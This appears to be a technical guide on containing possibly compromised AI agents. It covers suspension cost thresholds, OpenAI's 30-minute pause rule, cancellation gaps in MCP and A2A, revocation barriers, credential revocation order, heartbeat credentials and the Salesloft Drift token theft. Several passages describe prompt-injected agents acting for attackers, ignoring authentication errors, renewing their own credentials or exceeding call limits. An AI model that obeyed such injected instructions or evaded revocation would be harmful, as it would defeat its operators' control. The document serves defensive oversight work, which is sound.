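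Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised. Letting it run costs 600 × $10 = $6,000 if it is compromised and nothing if it is sound, so the expected cost is $6,000 × p. Suspending it at once costs $2,000 if it is sound. If it is compromised, the company will have to suspend it sooner or later anyway, so that cost is the same either way and drops out. The expected cost of suspending at once is therefore $2,000 × (1 − p), and suspension is cheaper when

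6,000p > 2,000(1 − p), which means p > 0.25.

In general, if the agent would make N writes during the investigation, each doing average harm h, and a false stop costs C, the company should stop the agent when

p > C / (C + N·h).

At 25 percent, three of every four stops would be false. That may seem too many, but three false stops cost $6,000, as much as letting one compromised agent run for half an hour. The threshold is sensitive to the figures:

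| Change to the example | Harm from waiting if compromised | Stop above this probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | 25% |
| The investigation takes 10 minutes | $2,000 | 50% |
| The investigation takes an hour | $12,000 | 14% |
| Each write does $1 of harm | $600 | 77% |
| Each write does $100 of harm | $60,000 | 3% |
| A good fallback cuts the cost of a false stop to $500 | $6,000 | 8% |

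Stopping an agent that really is compromised adds a cost D, because it loses evidence and warns the attacker. The threshold then becomes C / (C + N·h − D). If D is $2,000, the threshold rises from 25 to 33 percent. If D reaches $6,000, stopping early never saves money.

Treating the cost of a false stop as fixed is a simplification. If the cost instead grows by the minute, in proportion to the harm from waiting, the length of the investigation no longer affects the threshold. The formula also counts the same harm for every write, though a hijacked agent might make its one large payment in the first minute. The company should require human approval for irreversible actions from the start.

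The hardest number to estimate is p. Suppose one session in a thousand is compromised, and the alarm goes off in 90 percent of compromised sessions and 1 percent of sound ones. In 100,000 sessions, that gives 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so a single alarm means only an 8 percent chance of compromise, which is too low to justify stopping the agent in the original example. But taking a minute to look for a second sign adds only about $17 in expected harm, and an independent, equally reliable sign would raise the probability to 89 percent.

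A faster agent could do too much harm in a minute to wait for human review, so an automatic trigger would have to suspend it first. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates that a 60-second delay in revocation permits about 6,000 unauthorised calls, or 100 a second. If each call did $10 of harm, the delay would cost $60,000. However, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) found in a small laboratory study that automatic triggers also cut off legitimate agents.

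### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation that triggered it continue. Since the July incident, the company has required more certainty before letting activity continue. Automated monitors examine its models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff may end the experiment immediately. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

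The company is also developing a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and tools to halt them by workload, agent type or task. It plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

The rule prevents an inconclusive investigation from keeping a suspect agent running indefinitely. But it still allows 30 minutes of activity, and OpenAI aims to send the notification within another 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the problem. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent making 20 writes a minute would make 1,200 before the pause. A company using the rule should treat 30 minutes as the latest time to act, and pause the agent sooner if the probability of compromise is already above its threshold.

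OpenAI wrote the rule for research, where an unnecessary pause mostly delays an experiment. An unnecessary pause would do more harm in a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations, so the hospital might need a tested fallback before it could adopt the same default.

### Suspending, revoking for good, and how wide to cut

While the cause is uncertain, the company should suspend the agent so that it can resume work if it turns out to be sound. Credentials are easier to replace, so the company should permanently revoke the payment key at once if a thief may have copied it. Permanently revoking the agent's own authority makes sense once an investigation confirms that the agent should never have had it, or if nobody can establish what is wrong with the agent.

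NIST suggests considering how long a containment measure should last, and its examples include a few hours, two weeks and permanently. A suspension needs a review date, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. But it should not expire automatically. Ghifiardi favours narrow, reversible responses and used a 15-minute block, which in the worked example would end halfway through the investigation and let a compromised agent make 300 more writes. CoSAI's registry also needs a "suspended" state, because a responder who can only record a suspended agent as "active" or "revoked" will mislead colleagues.

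The company can also restrict an agent without stopping it. In CoSAI's example of an agent that processes invoices, responders can narrow its credentials, remove permissions that users delegated to it, or require a person to approve each payment. Requiring approval would suit the travel agent after a single weak alarm, since staff could still get their flights.

How many agents to revoke depends on the suspected cause. If an email planted a false instruction, every agent that reads the same mailbox or shares the same memory is suspect. If the model itself misbehaves, every agent that uses it is suspect. NIST warns that a superficial search can make an incident look smaller than it is and let it continue on other systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which considers existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for AI, warns that organisations unable to see how far an incident reaches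 may instead suspend entire systems unnecessarily.

The company can apply its threshold to each agent separately. Suppose the costs are the same for every agent, and the company puts the probability of compromise at 60 percent for the travel agent, 30 percent for the helper that shares its memory, and 2 percent for an unconnected expenses agent. With a threshold of 25 percent, it should suspend the travel agent and the helper and leave the expenses agent running. The calculation is less reliable if the agents are one another's fallback, because stopping them all then costs more than the sum of the costs of stopping each one alone.

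### How false reports become an attack

Anyone who can get an agent suspended can use that power against its owner. At $2,000 for each false stop, a person who sent a convincing false report every half hour would cost the travel company $96,000 a day.

NIST advises organisations to take outsiders' reports seriously but to verify that an incident has occurred. An outside report should therefore start an investigation, but only a few authenticated people and systems should be able to order a stop. Ghifiardi's system accepted alerts only from a sensor at a verified address, then signed them before sending them to the gateway. The gateway rejected any that were forged, repeated or more than 30 seconds old. Without the checks for repetition and age, an attacker who had recorded one genuine alert could send it again each time the company restored the agent.

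A signature shows where an alert came from but not whether it is correct. An attacker could email the travel agent text that looks like prompt injection, causing a detector to suspend the agent even though the agent ignored the text. This is harder to do if the trigger responds to what the agent does rather than what it receives. The block must also apply to the right agent. Ghifiardi notes that identifying clients by network address can affect others who share that address.

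Limiting the number of reports would not solve the problem, because an attacker could use up the allowance before starting a real attack. Matching the response to the evidence is better. An anonymous tip barely changes the probability of compromise, so it might justify a quick check or human approval of payments. A signed message from the airline listing bookings that nobody ordered could justify immediate suspension. Requiring a second person to approve a company-wide stop would protect against a thief who has stolen one responder's login, though it would also delay the stop in a real emergency.

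## Stopping work already under way

Ending the travel agent's process does not stop work that can continue without it, such as the hotel payment waiting in a queue at ten past nine. The agent may also have left other work of this kind: a nightly job that rebooks a flight if the fare drops, a seat reservation that the airline will turn into a ticket at noon, a request for the airline to contact the company's server when a better seat comes free (a callback), and a hotel search that a remote agent is finishing.

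Zhu and Wang define a carrier as anything that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority after the agent has gone. Revoking the login token closes only one carrier. Any of the others can still produce a late effect, one that happens after the operator believes the agent has stopped.

### What cancellation promises

Killing an agent's process may not stop the work it requested through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For an ordinary request to a remote server, a closed connection counts as a cancellation, but MCP lets the server ignore the cancellation if it cannot cancel the request. For a long job, the server can instead return a task ID, which the agent uses later to collect the result. MCP's *Tasks* overview lists surviving a client's crash or disconnection as an advantage of this design. This is useful when a laptop loses its connection, but it also lets a task continue after the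 company has killed the agent that requested it.

To cancel a task, someone has to send the server a separate request containing the task's ID. The extension has methods for checking, updating and cancelling tasks but not for listing them, so a company whose only record of the IDs was in the agent's memory may have no way to cancel the tasks. A2A has a method for listing tasks, but it shows only those the caller's credentials allow it to see. A company that revokes the agent's credentials first should therefore make sure its responders have their own access.

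Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but need not stop the work. The task may continue to show as "working" and may even finish normally. The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the request. This is reasonable for a user who no longer wants a report, but a company stopping a compromised agent should keep the task ID and check until the task reaches a final state. It should also log any late reply to a cancelled ordinary request. The MCP guidance is to ignore such replies, but one could be the company's first notice that the airline has issued a ticket.

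Whether a tool stops when cancelled also depends on how its developer wrote it. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit sends the tool a cancellation signal but never forcibly ends its code, so a long-running tool keeps running unless the developer has written code to check for the signal.

A2A similarly doesn't guarantee cancellation. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server attempts to cancel a task but may not succeed, since the task may have finished or reached a stage at which the server cannot cancel it. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that cancelling a finished task returns an error, which responders should investigate because it may mean that the booking went through. Even after a successful cancellation, the caller cannot tell whether the agent has passed the job to someone else, because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque and shows the task's state but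 not the agent's tools, memory or plan. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* states that callers should expect no further updates on a task after a supported cancellation, but the lack of updates doesn't prove that the task had no effects.

The protocols could hardly guarantee more, because a server may be unable to recall a payment it has already sent to a bank. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for running agents and found their stop functions weaker than their names imply.

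### The cut and the barriers

Zhu and Wang (September 2026) propose a way to establish that an agent's old authority can cause no further effects, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, such as the travel team's grant allowing the agent to book trips. Each root has a version number, called an epoch, and the system records the root and epoch that each job, message and credential relies on.

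The company begins with a cut, a single transaction in a permanent ledger that retires version 7 of the travel grant at 9:12:00 and moves the counter to 8. The transaction also freezes two lists, one of every service and message channel that work under the grant could reach, and one of every message already sent under version 7. From then on, the issuer refuses to create, delegate or enlarge any authority under version 7. Version 8 authorises nothing until someone makes a new grant.

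The cut does not stop the queued hotel payment, which already has the authority it needs. To stop it, every service that can accept an effect must install a barrier, a rule that refuses anything relying on version 7. Each service must apply the rule at the last point where it can still refuse. If the hotel's payment system checked the version only when a job entered the queue, a payment queued at nine would still go through at noon.

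Services will not all install their barriers at the same time. Suppose the hotel has 30 payments of $200 in its queue, processes one every ten seconds, and installs its barrier a minute after the cut. Six payments, worth $1,200, go through, and the barrier blocks the other 24. Zhu and Wang allow for these six payments but require the hotel to issue a receipt for each, proving that it accepted the payment before installing the barrier. The hotel records the payments and the barrier in the same log, which shows their order without anyone having to compare the hotel's clock with the company's. The receipts also give the company an exact list of payments it may want to reverse.

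### Messages in transit and the three verdicts

Two services can correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. For example, the helper's server might report an empty queue just after sending a payment request, and the hotel might report one just before receiving it.

To catch this, Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier. Each message on the frozen list must have one record of being sent and exactly one record of how it ended. The receiver may have accepted it as part of a job that the system is tracking, a barrier may have rejected it, or it may have expired at a deadline that the service enforces. If T is the frozen list, S the identifiers in the sending records and F those in the final records, the requirement is

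S = T = F,

with each identifier appearing once in each. Comparing totals would not be enough, because if one message disappeared and another arrived twice, the totals would still match.

Each service then signs a report on its barrier, its remaining jobs and its messages. A verifier combines the reports and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that every service on the list has a barrier, every relevant effect accepted before a barrier has a receipt, every message is accounted for, and every remaining job has ended or now relies on other valid authority.
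- **Not quiescent** means that the verifier has found a specific problem, such as a job that is still open or an effect that a service accepted after its barrier.
- **Indeterminate** means that the verifier has found no such problem but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

If one service has a live job and another has sent no report, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the live job is known. A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict applies only to one retired grant, so the agent's process may still be running under a different grant. Effects that services accepted before their barriers also remain in place.

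### A worker with two principals

Zhu and Wang's main example is a worker that serves two principals, like the hotel helper that works for the travel team under grant A and the events team under grant B. The helper has reserved a room under A, and an instruction to pay is waiting in its queue. The company now wants to retire A.

Shutting down the helper would also stop the events team's bookings, but if it keeps running, it could complete A's payment using the access it still has under B. The solution is to track authority for each job instead of for each worker. The system records which grants would be enough to authorise a job and which of them the job is actually using. The helper might hold four jobs:

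| Job | Sufficient authority | Authority in use | What happens when A retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for an employee's room | A | A | The hotel's barrier refuses the payment |
| Reserve 40 rooms for a conference | B | B | The job continues |
| Book a room for an employee speaking at the conference | A or B | A | The job continues only if it gets new authorisation under B |
| Upgrade the speaker's room, which needs both teams' approval | A and B together | A and B together | The job stops |

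To move work such as the speaker's booking safely from grant A to grant B, the system has to repeat the authorisation check against the current version of B, not just change the label. It then has to switch the job over in a single step without changing what the job does or how much it may spend, so a $300 booking cannot become a $500 one. Any further jobs the booking has created do not move with it, and each needs its own authorisation.

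Just after the cut, the verdict on A is "not quiescent" because the payment message is still waiting. It becomes "quiescent" once the hotel has refused the payment, the speaker's booking has moved to B, the upgrade has stopped, and the remaining reports are complete. The verdict would be "indeterminate" if the queue stopped responding before anyone had confirmed that the message was there, and nothing else was known to be live. The helper can work for the events team throughout this process.

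### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang tested the method on a local ledger, with a worker running as a separate process and a service that could accept or refuse its effects. The effects were only records, so no money moved. In the main comparison, the controller intervened only after the worker confirmed that it had scheduled a job. The worker acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the job anyway.

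| Intervention | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut with a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut with a barrier, then a restart of the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Cut with a barrier, then an attempt by a process that had opened the ledger before the cut | 1 | Refused |

The worker had scheduled the same job before each intervention in the main comparison, so the barrier explains why the service refused the effect in some runs and accepted it in others. The last two rows cover faults that a real system would have to survive. A restart must not erase the barrier, and a process with an old copy of the records must not act on that copy.

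Ten other cases tested the rest of the method. The verdict was "indeterminate" in two cases with missing evidence and "not quiescent" in two with an open job or a message in transit. In another case, the service accepted one effect before the cut and a second between the cut and the barrier, and the verdict became "quiescent" only after both had receipts. The system refused a job that needed A and B together but presented only B.

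All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker produced the same result for all 17. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally expose a change.

The results show that the program follows its design, but not how often late effects occur in practice. Zhu and Wang programmed the worker to act after acknowledging the cancellation, and they compared late effects across seven runs. They did not test a real MCP server, A2A agent or commercial queue. They also prove that a "quiescent" verdict is always correct under their assumptions, which include every service enforcing its barrier and reporting truthfully. Separate evidence is needed to show that a real service does both.

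### Services that cannot be checked or blocked

The most serious limit is that some services provide no way to find out what work remains or to block it. Suppose the hotel chain's agent is such a service. It may have finished everything, or it may have a delayed callback that will charge the travel company tonight. If the company has the same evidence in both cases, a verifier that correctly returns "quiescent" in the first will also return it in the second, where it is wrong. Better analysis of the same evidence cannot solve this, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate".

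Such services may be common. A2A lets a caller check a task's state, but a hotel chain that follows the protocol can still hide its queued payments and its dealings with other agents. MCP's task states do not provide enough evidence either. Zhu and Wang would require proof that the task had ended, an account of any further work it had created, and a barrier at the service that carries out the effect. Companies would need to add these themselves or persuade their suppliers to.

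A company can sometimes place the barrier elsewhere. If the hotel chain can charge the company only through its payment provider, and the provider can refuse charges under the old grant, the company can prevent late payments without knowing what the chain's agent is doing. The chain could still make the booking and send an invoice later. If the chain reliably cancels unpaid reservations after 24 hours, the company can also wait for those to lapse. However, Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy and the maximum delay is known.

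The guarantee also depends on a complete list of services. If the agent signed up with a fare-alert site that nobody recorded, the verifier could return "quiescent" while that site was still able to trigger a booking. If all the agent's calls have to pass through the gateway, the company can add each service to the list before allowing the agent to use it.

When the list is complete, a single unreachable service can prevent a "quiescent" verdict for the whole grant. If a company relies on 20 services, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being unable to report at any given moment, at least one report will be missing about 18 percent of the time. The company will be tempted to treat "indeterminate" as good enough. It is safer to identify the services that have not reported, block payments to them where possible, and keep the grant's status open until they do.

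## Revoking an agent's own credentials

Barriers stop work that the travel agent has already started, but anyone who holds its credentials can still start more. At ten past nine the agent has a login token (an access token in OAuth), a refresh token and a payment key. It may also have a workload certificate, which identifies a running program to other servers. The company has to revoke these in different places, and if it does so in the wrong order, the agent can immediately replace a revoked credential.

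### What ends each credential

| Credential | What revokes it | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key, such as the payment key | The provider disables it | Other keys to the same account, and any access a thief created with this one |
| Access token that services check with the issuer | The issuer marks it invalid | The refresh token, and access at any service that reuses an earlier answer |
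| Self-contained signed access token | Only expiry, unless the issuer can send services a notice or a list | The token itself, until it expires |
| Refresh token | The issuer marks it invalid | Access tokens already issued, unless the issuer cancels them too |
| Workload certificate | The issuer refuses to renew it | The certificate itself, until it expires |

Many providers let a customer hold two valid static keys at once so that a planned rotation doesn't interrupt service. After a theft, the customer should disable the stolen key before switching to a new one, even if this interrupts service.

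Workload certificates behave more like self-contained tokens than like web certificates. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) reports that in SPIFFE/SPIRE, a widely used system for issuing them, they typically last an hour and the issuer can't actively revoke them. The company must also delete the agent's registration, or the certificate will renew automatically. Many cloud services let a program exchange its certificate for access tokens. A certificate used this way works like a refresh token, so the company should deal with it just as early.

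Restoring an agent from a backup can undo the revocation of its credentials. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an identical copy of an earlier version of an agent can bring back an identity that its operator has retired. The record of revocations should therefore be kept outside the agent, where a restored backup cannot overwrite it.

### What OAuth revocation does

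Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote RFC 7009, the OAuth revocation standard, mainly for routine events, such as a user logging out or uninstalling an app. The app sends the issuer the token it no longer needs, along with its own credentials. The issuer checks that the app is genuine and that the token belongs to it, then invalidates the token. The standard notes that it is not, in general, a countermeasure against token theft.

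The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When the company revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those it issued under the same grant. If the company revokes an access token, the issuer can choose whether to cancel the refresh token too, so the refresh token may remain valid.

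A revocation request must contain the token itself. If a thief has used a stolen refresh token to get a new access token, the company has never seen the new token and cannot include it in a request. Responders then need the issuer's administrative controls to cancel the whole grant. The standard allows issuers to cancel grants this way but does not define how.

The issuer's reply is also weak evidence that a token has been revoked, because the issuer reports success even if the token was invalid to begin with. A responder who pastes in the wrong string will therefore still be told that the revocation succeeded. A better test is to try the old token at the airline and see whether the airline refuses it. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the responder has to assume that the token still exists and retry the revocation.

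### The order in which to act

Suppose the company revokes only the access token, at 9:12. The agent's next call fails, and its software presents the refresh token to get a new access token, as it would if the old one had expired. If the issuer's tokens last an hour, the new one is valid until 10:12, twelve minutes after the revoked token would have expired.

The company should therefore begin with whatever can produce other credentials:

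1. Disable the agent's registration with each issuer, so that it cannot get new tokens or certificates.
2. Cancel the refresh tokens, or preferably the whole grant.
3. Revoke the access tokens, and ask services that verify tokens locally to block the agent.
4. Try each old credential and confirm that every service refuses it.

Responders should use an administrator's account throughout, because once they have disabled the agent's registration, the issuer may reject revocation requests that rely on the agent's own credentials.

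Disabling static keys does not depend on any of these steps, so a second person should do it at the same time, starting with the payment key. No one should issue new credentials until the cause is known.

### How much expiry alone lets through

If nothing but expiry ends a credential, every call the agent makes before then succeeds. At v calls a minute, with L minutes left, the exposure is

E = v × L.

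An agent making 50 calls a minute can make 3,000 with a token that has an hour left, and 250 with one that has five minutes left. These are worst cases, and the averages are half as large if the decision to revoke falls at a random point in the token's life. Faster agents do proportionally more damage. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives a figure of 5,000 operations a minute, which would allow 25,000 calls in five minutes, though Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software.

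These numbers overstate the benefit of shorter token lifetimes because, as Deochake points out, exposure also includes the time before anyone notices the problem. If the company takes 20 minutes to notice, the agent makes another 1,000 calls in that time. The worst-case totals become 4,000 calls with hour-long tokens and 1,250 with five-minute ones, so cutting the lifetime to a twelfth cuts the total by about two thirds. Five-minute tokens also require twelve times as many renewals, and an outage at the issuer would stop every agent within five minutes.

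### Four strategies, simulated

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin, also at Okta, uses a simulation to compare expiry with three alternatives. The issuer can notify every holder of a credential at once and wait for acknowledgements, the system can check the credential with the issuer at intervals, or the credential can permit a fixed number of calls, n, before the agent has to ask the issuer for another. The simulation ran each strategy ten times in three settings and measured time in abstract units called ticks.

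| Strategy | Maximum calls after revocation | One fast agent | Ten slow agents | Five agents, sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Speed × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Periodic check | Speed × (network delay + checking interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Limit of n calls | n for each credential | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

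The fast agent updated sales records at 100 calls a tick, with either a token that lasted 60 ticks or a limit of 50 calls. The results come from putting those numbers into the formulas, so they confirm that the program works more than they test the idea. For periodic checks, the setting's five-tick network delay gives a maximum of 2,800 calls, but Parakhin gets an exact match with 2,400 by assuming a one-tick delay.

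The other two settings are more informative. The slow agents handled bank payments, and each had a 50 percent chance of acting in any tick. The call limit did slightly worse than expiry there, since a slow agent takes a long time to use up 60 calls. It also helped expiry that the tokens happened to run out 20 ticks after the revocation. In the third setting, a drop in an automated trust score triggered the revocation, and expiry allowed 184 times as many unauthorised calls as the call limit. But those tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted 300, so they could not have expired during it. A company can therefore learn little from that ratio about tokens with a sensible lifetime.

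The call limit's main advantage is that the maximum number of calls stays the same however fast the agent works. The agent must renew its credential once every n calls, so renewals equal 2 percent of calls when n is 50 and 10 percent when n is 10. An agent with ten 50-call credentials can make 500 calls, and Parakhin concedes that an attacker could choose the most harmful ones. In the simulation, the agent keeps its own count. In a real system, the relying party or the gateway would need to count, because a hijacked agent could ignore its own limit.

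### Credentials that need constant renewal

Deochake's heartbeat credentials stop working unless a parent keeps renewing them. The parent can be another agent, but the travel agent's own parent should be a server that the travel agent cannot reach, since a hijacked agent would keep renewing its own credentials.

Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to the agent. When the agent tries to book a seat, the airline sends it a random number. The agent combines this number with the latest heartbeat, signs the result with its own key and sends it back with its credential, which contains the agent's public key. The airline checks by its own clock that the heartbeat is no more than three periods old. It then verifies the heartbeat with the parent's public key, which it already holds, confirms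 that the credential is tied to that parent, and verifies the agent's signature with the key in the credential. The company can stop the agent by stopping the heartbeats, without having to send a message to the agent, the airline or the issuer.

The longest time for which the agent can continue is

W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε,

where W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δh is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the error in the relying party's clock. The interval appears because the airline counts whole periods, so a heartbeat from the start of one period lasts almost ten seconds longer than one from the end. With accurate clocks the limit is 40 seconds, or about 33 calls at 50 a minute. A clock that runs 30 seconds slow raises it to 70 seconds.

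Deochake tested the design with five GPT-4o-mini workers that called tools continuously. After the experimenter killed their parent, workers with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for another 59 minutes. Workers with heartbeats, set to a 20-second limit, made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the benefit came entirely from stopping sooner. In another test, an injected instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors, but all ten of its attempts after the cut-off failed. The paper's headline 90-fold reduction compares 40 seconds with an hour-long token, and the reduction is 7.5-fold against a five-minute credential.

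The same property makes an outage dangerous, because a relying party cannot tell a parent that has stopped sending heartbeats on purpose from one that has crashed. Legitimate agents therefore freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats. Deochake calls such freezes unacceptable for mission-critical work. In a simulation that lost 10 percent of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused only 0.15 percent of requests, because they refused an agent only after it missed four heartbeats in a row. Real outages are seldom so random, and if the company's heartbeat server goes down, all agents stop receiving heartbeats at once.

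Sending heartbeats by two separate routes helps with network faults. The other remedies make revocation slower. A grace period of three intervals raises the limit from 40 to 70 seconds. The parent can also issue heartbeats in advance. A ten-minute supply keeps agents working through a ten-minute outage, but it also lets a hijacked agent keep working for ten minutes after the company stops the parent. The company could shorten that time by replacing the parent's key, but it would have to contact every relying party, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

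A thief who copies the agent's key and its latest heartbeat loses access when the parent stops making heartbeats. But if the thief copies the parent's key, they can make heartbeats indefinitely, and the company then has to deal with a stolen signing key. Adoption is also an obstacle, because the company can add the check to its own services, but the airline and the payment provider would have to add it to theirs.

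### Keeping the keys away from the agent

A broker avoids the need for the provider's cooperation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a model in which the agent asks the broker for a credential at the start of each task. The broker checks the request against the maximum access the application may ever have, then issues a token for that task alone. A thief could still steal the token, but the agent holds it only briefly. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft rather than an adopted standard, would wrap the underlying OAuth tokens so that the agent never sees them.

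A broker could hold the payment key and forward the agent's requests. When the agent asks to pay a hotel $200, the broker checks the request, adds the key and sends both to the payment provider. When the alarm goes off, the company tells the broker to refuse the agent's requests. The company does not have to contact the provider or change the key, because the agent never had it. This lets the company immediately stop the agent from using the crudest credential in the inventory, which neither expiry nor heartbeats can do without changes at the provider.

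The broker makes routine revocation easier too. Besides leaks and suspected injections, Surapani and colleagues list the end of a task, the removal of a tool and a change of model or prompt as reasons to revoke. Few companies would contact five providers every time an agent finished a booking, but a broker could revoke the agent's access automatically.

However, a hijacked agent can misuse the broker until someone blocks the agent. If that takes ten minutes, an agent making 50 calls a minute can make 500 calls. A broker outage also stops forwarded calls immediately, whereas heartbeats would let calls continue for up to 40 seconds.

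*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's key in secure hardware on its machine. Access tokens work only together with that key, so a thief who copies a token from a log file cannot use it elsewhere. A counter rises with each signature. If a relying party sees that the counter has not risen, it treats this as a sign of a copied key and revokes the credential. If the company's login server revokes the agent, the device destroys the keys. This defends well against theft but much less well against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still get the hardware to sign its requests.

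For most companies, the best choice is probably short-lived tokens where the provider supports them and a broker for static keys. But the broker is the most attractive target for a thief, since it holds everyone's keys.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift also held its customers' credentials in one place, although it was not a broker in this sense. It was an AI chat agent, owned by the software company Salesloft, that companies used on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. The attacker did not need to hijack the chat agent's model to take them. The Hacker News (2025) reports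 that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens.

From August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used Drift's tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Revoking both kinds together was right, but it came two days after the last theft Google reported.

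Shorter-lived tokens would not have prevented the data theft that Cloudflare (2025) describes. The attacker first logged in on August 12 and spent several days studying the system. The main export, on August 17, took just over three minutes, so a token that expired after five minutes would still have allowed it. A limit of 50 calls might not have stopped it either, because the attacker used a bulk export job rather than reading cases one by one.

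Salesloft's notice on August 20 asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. It did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025), and it told customers who did not use Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Reconnecting gave Drift new tokens before any investigator had cleared its systems. Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired, later dated the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Salesloft has not reported any theft of the replacement tokens, but its advice risked giving new credentials to a compromised system.

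On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the first revocation. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

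Customers who had connected other services to Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves, at each provider. For the OAuth connections, Salesloft replaced the central keys that identified Drift to other services, and said this invalidated all the affected tokens. It took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16, but restored some connections later.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News, while teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after detecting unauthorized access attempts* later put the number at roughly 760. Kolhe blames the lack of a shared way to tell all these organisations that a token was no longer valid, which explains some of the delay. Cloudflare, for instance, learned of the breach only on August 23. But Salesforce could revoke its own Drift tokens centrally, and did so once somebody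 had noticed the theft, so a faster signal would not have helped before then.

The attacker searched the stolen data for cloud keys and passwords, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Revoking Drift's access did not invalidate the credentials in that data. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen support cases and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. In November 2025, TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* linked the August breach to a new one at Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets from the Drift theft to reach 285 more Salesforce accounts. Salesforce again revoked every access and refresh token for the applications involved.

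## Getting a revocation enforced everywhere, and proving it

Salesforce could revoke Drift's tokens centrally because it had issued them and ran the service that accepted them. At the travel company, the login server issues the agent's token, but other systems accept or reject it. Suppose the company runs eight gateways, two each for the calendar, airline, hotel and payment tools. To save time, each gateway keeps its own copy of the agent's permissions instead of checking with the login server on every call. At 9:12 the login server records that it has revoked the agent's access, but the agent can keep working through any gateway that has not updated its copy.

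Services that verify self-contained tokens on their own have the same weakness. Microsoft's login service, for example, usually applies its access policies only when it issues a token, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

### Pushing and polling

The login server can send notice of a revocation to other systems (push), or they can request it (polling). Two internet standards cover these methods, and both use a security event token, a short, usually signed statement that something has happened, such as the end of a login session. Despite its name, the token doesn't give access to anything. A server called a receiver accepts these events and can pass them on to several gateways.

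With push delivery, the receiver checks that the event is genuine and from an accepted sender, stores it, and replies with code 202 ("accepted"). *RFC 8935* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) advises receivers to reply before processing the event further, so that the sender does not have to wait. The login server may therefore get its 202 before any gateway has blocked the agent. After replying, the receiver cannot count on getting the event again. The standard also says that events "are not commands", so a receiver may ignore those it has no use for.

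With polling, the sender keeps events in a buffer until the receiver collects them. If the receiver polls once a minute, an agent making 50 calls a minute can make up to 50 more before the receiver learns that its credential was revoked. Backman, Jones and colleagues' *RFC 8936* lets the sender hold the request open until it has an event to return, which removes most of this delay. But the sender may discard events left uncollected for too long. A receiver returning from a long outage may have missed a revocation, so it should check with the issuer which credentials are currently valid.

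### Shared signals

The Shared Signals Framework adds a way to set up and manage these deliveries. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes identity standards, approved the final version in September 2025. The receiver opens a "stream" with the sender and chooses which events it wants and about whom. However, *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) lets each deployment decide whether an event is only informational or requires enforcement.

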